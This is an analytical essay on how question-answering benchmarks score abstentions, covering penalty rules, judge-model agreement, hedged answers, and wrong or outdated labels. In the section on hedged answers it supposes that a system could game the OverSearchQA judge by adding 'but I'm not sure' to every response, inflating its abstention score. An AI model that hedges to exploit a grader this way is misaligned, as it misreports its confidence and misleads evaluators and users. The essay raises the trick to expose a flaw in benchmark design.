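Each system ranks first under at least one rule. A ranks first when abstentions earn no points and wrong answers aren't penalized. B ranks first under SQuAD 2.0's rule because its 40 abstentions on false premises earn as much as right answers. With the 4-point penalty that Do Rosario and colleagues use, B loses 48 points for its 12 wrong answers and gains only 30 for its right ones, so it scores lower than a system that never answers.

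If a wrong answer scores −*k* and an abstention scores 0, A's total is 40 − 60*k*, B's is 30 − 12*k* and C's is 0. B has the highest total when *k* is between about 0.2 and 2.5.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* uses abstention F1 as its main measure on AbstentionBench. Like WebDetective's Good Refusal F1, it combines precision, the share of a system's abstentions that are correct, with recall, which here equals abstention accuracy. B's precision is 40/58 and its recall is 40/50, which gives an F1 of 74%. C's precision is only 50%, but its recall is 100%, so its F1 is just 7 points lower. Because abstention F1 doesn't measure whether answers are correct, B would still score 74% if all 32 of its answers to answerable questions were wrong. The paper therefore also reports accuracy on answerable questions.

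### What "I don't know" leaves out

CRAG gives a point for the response "invalid question" when the premise is false. If B had given that response to the 40 false-premise questions it abstained on, its CRAG-style score would rise from +0.18 to (30 + 40 − 12)/100, or +0.58. With a penalty of 4, it would rise from −0.18 to +0.22, ahead of C.

To gain those points without guessing, B has to distinguish a false premise from a fact it has failed to find. If it can't, it might answer "invalid question" in all 58 cases. It would then lose a point on each of the 18 answerable questions it had declined, for a score of +0.40. That is still better than +0.18, but only because half the questions have false premises. Using the phrase indiscriminately raises B's score only when the share of false premises is above about 31%, and CRAG's share is 12%.

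Some tests, such as HopRefusalBench and RefusalBench, credit an abstention only if it gives the right reason. Under this rule, B could lose credit for some of its 40 credited responses and could not gain any. Its SQuAD-style score would be between 30% and 70%, depending on how many of its reasons were right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports the abstention rate and the share of correct reasons separately, so a reader can see how much of the loss comes from each.

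### Why one total is not enough

All the combined scores depend on the mix of questions. Under SQuAD 2.0's rule, B outscores A only if more than 20% of the questions are unanswerable. Under the 4-point penalty, B scores 30 − 4 × 2 = 22 points on the answerable half, while A and C score zero. C outscores B only when more than about 35% of the questions have false premises, a far larger share than most assistants are likely to receive.

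Reporting separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions avoids this problem. A has an answer accuracy of 80% and an abstention accuracy of 0%, B has 60% and 80%, and C has 0% and 100%. Anyone who knows what share of their users' questions are unanswerable can weight the two figures to match. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues similarly argue in OverSearchQA that reporting both figures lets readers compare systems without working out the effects of precision and class balance.

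Two systems with the same pair of accuracies can still give different numbers of wrong answers. Suppose a fourth system, D, matches B except that it guesses wrongly on the 18 answerable questions that B declined. D's accuracies are also 60% and 80%, but it gives 30 wrong answers instead of 12. Its CRAG-style score is therefore zero instead of +0.18, and with a penalty of 4 it scores −0.90. A third figure, the rate of wrong answers on answerable questions, would distinguish B from D. With all three figures, a reader can recalculate any of the scores based on a fixed penalty.

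The scoring rule should depend on how the system will be used. Plain accuracy is enough for comparing search methods on questions with known answers, especially if someone will check the output. A test of an assistant that answers from a company's documents should use a realistic mix of questions and penalize errors according to the harm they cause. If members of the public will ask it questions based on misconceptions, correcting the false premise should score higher than "I don't know". A test should require a specific reason for not answering when another program will act on that reason, for example by asking the user for a missing detail or searching a different collection.

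### How often judges and people agree

All of these rules require telling an abstention from an answer. OverSearchQA and HopRefusalBench use judge models for this, and both teams compared the judge's decisions with a person's.

For OverSearchQA, one annotator reviewed 100 of GPT-4o-mini's responses to unanswerable questions. The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the annotator on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge saw an abstention, so it counted four more abstentions than the annotator did. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues call this bias "conservative", although it raises abstention scores. They also write that it doesn't systematically favor any model, but that can't be determined from one model's responses. A 4-point bias would matter little if it were the same with and without search, but if it differed, it could account for much of the 2.5-point average drop in abstention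 among the eight models other than Hermes.

Xie, Sun and colleagues report 87.2% agreement for HopRefusalBench (75 of 86 responses). With samples this small, the 3-point difference from OverSearchQA could easily be due to chance. The judging task for HopRefusalBench was also harder, since the judge had to choose among five outcomes instead of two.

The published precision and recall for each outcome are enough to reconstruct the counts. The human reviewer labeled 31 responses as correct refusals and the judge labeled 29, with 27 in common. They therefore agreed on whether a response was a correct refusal, which determines the main score, in 80 of 86 cases (93%). In five other cases, they agreed that the response was a failure but disagreed about which kind.

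The reviewer set aside three more responses because the benchmark's stated reason for refusing was unreliable. Counting those as disagreements would lower agreement to 75 of 89, or 84.3%. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring the judge alone, but a model's published score includes errors from both the judge and the questions. Agreement was also lower without search (35 of 43) than with it (40 of 43). That difference may be due to chance too, but the benchmark mainly compares these two conditions.

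Agreement among judge models is weaker evidence because judges can share the same misreading. In OverSearchQA, pairs of judges agreed 92.3% of the time on average about whether a response was an abstention, compared with 84% agreement with the annotator.

Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges from different companies' model families, and all three agreed in 98.9% of cases. The judges' task was easier because they only had to compare a short factual answer with a reference. A separate classifier first decided whether each response was an answer or an abstention. In a trial run, that classifier failed without warning, and its fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer.

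The researchers fixed the fault before the main run. If they hadn't, it would have lowered CustomGPT.ai's score by about 0.44 points, OpenAI's by 0.13 and Gemini's by 0.01, based on the published abstention rates. Gemini, which almost never abstained, would have come first instead of second.

### Hedged answers

Many of the hard cases are responses that give an answer and express doubt about it. OverSearchQA uses one grading prompt for answerable questions and another for unanswerable ones, and a hedged answer can pass both. Under the first prompt, the judge should accept a response that names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the model isn't sure and would have to check. Under the second, a direct answer counts as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty.

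System A could exploit this by adding "but I'm not sure" to every response. Its answer accuracy would stay at 80%, while its abstention accuracy could rise from 0% to as much as 100%. It may not rise that far, because another part of the prompt instructs the judge to reject a response that expresses doubt about the question but still tries to answer it. These instructions conflict, which may explain some of the judge's disagreements with the annotator.

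Other tests have clearer rules for hedged answers. HopRefusalBench and FreshQA give them no credit. Chandradevan and colleagues count a hedged answer as wrong if it doesn't match the reference, though such answers made up about 1% of the wrong answers in their index-hole tests. An answer like "Perhaps two or three eggs, but I'm not certain" could therefore count as an abstention in OverSearchQA but get no credit in the other tests.

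Kirichenko and colleagues checked AbstentionBench's judge on 300 responses, which they chose to include likely errors of both kinds, making the test harder than a random sample would. Three annotators labeled the responses as full, partial or no abstention and discussed every case on which they weren't unanimous. OverSearchQA adapts AbstentionBench's judge prompt, but its judge can reply only "yes" or "no", so it must count each partial abstention as either a full abstention or none.

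Judge models may also penalize cautious wording in itself. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests models that grade answers to job-interview questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper suggests the model may have taken "I try to" as a lack of confidence. But the answer is also vague, which was the model's stated reason for the score, and grading an interview differs from checking a fact. The example is a reason to test judges with confident and hedged versions of the same answer, but it doesn't show that judges misgrade hedged answers in these benchmarks.

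### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels on the questions would make the scores wrong even with a perfect judge. Xie, Sun and colleagues reviewed 89 HopRefusalBench questions, a tenth of the set, and 80 passed. If the sample is typical, about 90 of the 889 questions have a fault, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 160.

Most of the faults don't affect whether a question is answerable. Of the 89 questions, only one was wrongly labeled as requiring a refusal, while four were incoherent and five had an inaccurate reason attached. A model can lose credit when the attached reason is inaccurate, but the faults are far too few to explain why the best model scored only 42.9%.

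The index-hole study shows how many labels can go wrong when a test maker removes an answer from a large collection. The table gives the number of questions left after each stage of its filter:

| Questions remaining after each check | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 2,837 | 5,918 |
| Answer is of a suitable type and length | 2,402 | 5,166 |
| Supporting articles are in the collection | 2,063 | 4,211 |
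| A supporting passage contains the answer | 1,989 | 4,035 |
| Answer appears in no more than 2,000 passages | 1,281 | 2,935 |
| Search finds a supporting passage | 748 | 1,634 |
| Answer no longer appears in the results after deletion | 257 | 783 |

The last check removed 491 of 748 questions (66%). For HotpotQA, it removed 52%. For each removed question, the answer still appeared among the next 50 results after the researchers had deleted every article that the benchmark credits. A test that deleted only those articles could have marked all of these questions unanswerable.

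The 66% probably overstates the problem, because the check looks for the answer's words, and a passage can contain a name without answering the question. The check can also miss an answer that is worded differently. But the result is consistent with Kochergin and Konovalov's finding that search results often contain the answer even when they include none of the credited documents.

Getting cleaner labels made the test narrower. The 257 questions are 9% of the original set, and they disproportionately concern facts that Wikipedia states in few places.

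A benchmark with a high penalty for wrong answers needs more careful labels, because label errors distort its scores more. Suppose a system correctly answers a question that the benchmark wrongly marks unanswerable. Under SQuAD 2.0's rule, it gets 0 points instead of 1. With a penalty of *k*, it gets −*k* instead of 1, a loss of 1 + *k*. If 5 of the 50 false-premise labels in the invented test were wrong and A had answered those 5 questions correctly, its true CRAG-style score would be −0.10 instead of −0.20. With a penalty of 4, it would be −1.75 instead of −2.00.

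### Labels that expire

A correct label can also become outdated. HopRefusalBench includes the question of which country will host the 2050 Olympics, and the correct response is that nobody knows. That label will become wrong when the organizers choose a host, years before the Games. If a question is labeled unanswerable because the documents don't contain the answer, the label becomes wrong as soon as someone adds a page that does.

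The reference answers to answerable questions can also go out of date. OverSearchQA pairs its question about the winner of the 2030 World Cup with "Where was the last world cup held?", for which the reference answer is Qatar. The 2026 men's tournament in Canada, Mexico and the United States made that answer outdated. The question also doesn't specify men's football, so it was arguably underspecified from the start.

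Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five older question sets for outdated reference answers. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, then an automated search to find the current answers. As of July 2025, the reference answer disagreed with the current one for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ.

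The BoolQ figure is hard to believe. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so a rate of 64% would mean that reversing every label would make the set more accurate. The automated search was right in about 90% of the cases that annotators checked, and its errors would tend to inflate all five figures. But some examples are clear, such as SelfAware still giving China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

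When a reference answer is outdated, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. On 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the set, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and did not match the outdated reference. Under a CRAG-style rule, it would have scored better on those questions by abstaining.

Freezing the documents makes scores more stable, because old documents keep a model's answers in line with old labels, but it also rewards outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Jiang and colleagues found that without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched the current answer more often than BoolQ's reference answer, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, it matched the reference answer more often, by 12.2 points.

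HopRefusalBench has models search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Once the 2050 host is public, a newer model could name it correctly from memory, and the benchmark would count the answer as a hallucination.

The study by Jiang and colleagues covers reference answers, not "unanswerable" labels, and the two go out of date differently. The answer to a question about the most populous country can change more than once, while the label on a question about a future event usually changes only once, when the answer becomes known, often on a predictable date. Benchmark maintainers could store that date with the question and remove or relabel it in time, much as FreshQA gives each question a date for its next review. They can't set such a date for unsolved problems or for facts missing from the documents.

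Xie, Gopinath and colleagues avoided some of this risk by leaving out AbstentionBench's category of questions whose answers may recently have changed.

### Proving that the web has no answer

Chandradevan and colleagues could verify their deletions by searching for each answer's exact words, because they already knew the answers and had a fixed collection of 21 million passages. The same check doesn't work for a question that supposedly has no answer anywhere on the web, because nobody has a complete copy of the web to search and, if the answer is unknown, there are no exact words to search for.

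Failed searches are evidence of absence, but they have a limit. Suppose there is an even chance that some page answers a question, and that a search finds such a page 80% of the time if it exists. After one failed search, the chance that the page exists falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

If further searches were independent, five failures would lower the chance that an answer exists to about 0.03%. In practice, searches often miss the same material, such as pages that require a login, scanned documents and sites that no search engine covers. If a tenth of answers are on pages that no search can reach, the chance never falls below 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, however many searches fail. An answer may also follow from several pages, none of which states it.

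For this reason, a test that uses the live web has to rely mainly on defects that someone can demonstrate. One reliable page about tiger reproduction is enough to show that a question about tiger eggs has a false premise. Two plausible meanings with different answers are enough to show that a question is underspecified. The winner of a future tournament is unknown because the tournament hasn't happened, although many pages may predict one. For an unsolved problem, the best evidence is a recent statement by experts that it is still open, which could still miss a new solution.

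The same limit applies to the agents being tested. HopRefusalBench doesn't count repeated failed searches as sufficient evidence for a correct refusal, which is fair because its questions contain a defect that an agent can identify. When a fact is just hard to find, an agent searching the live web can report that it found no answer, but it will rarely have grounds to claim that none exists.
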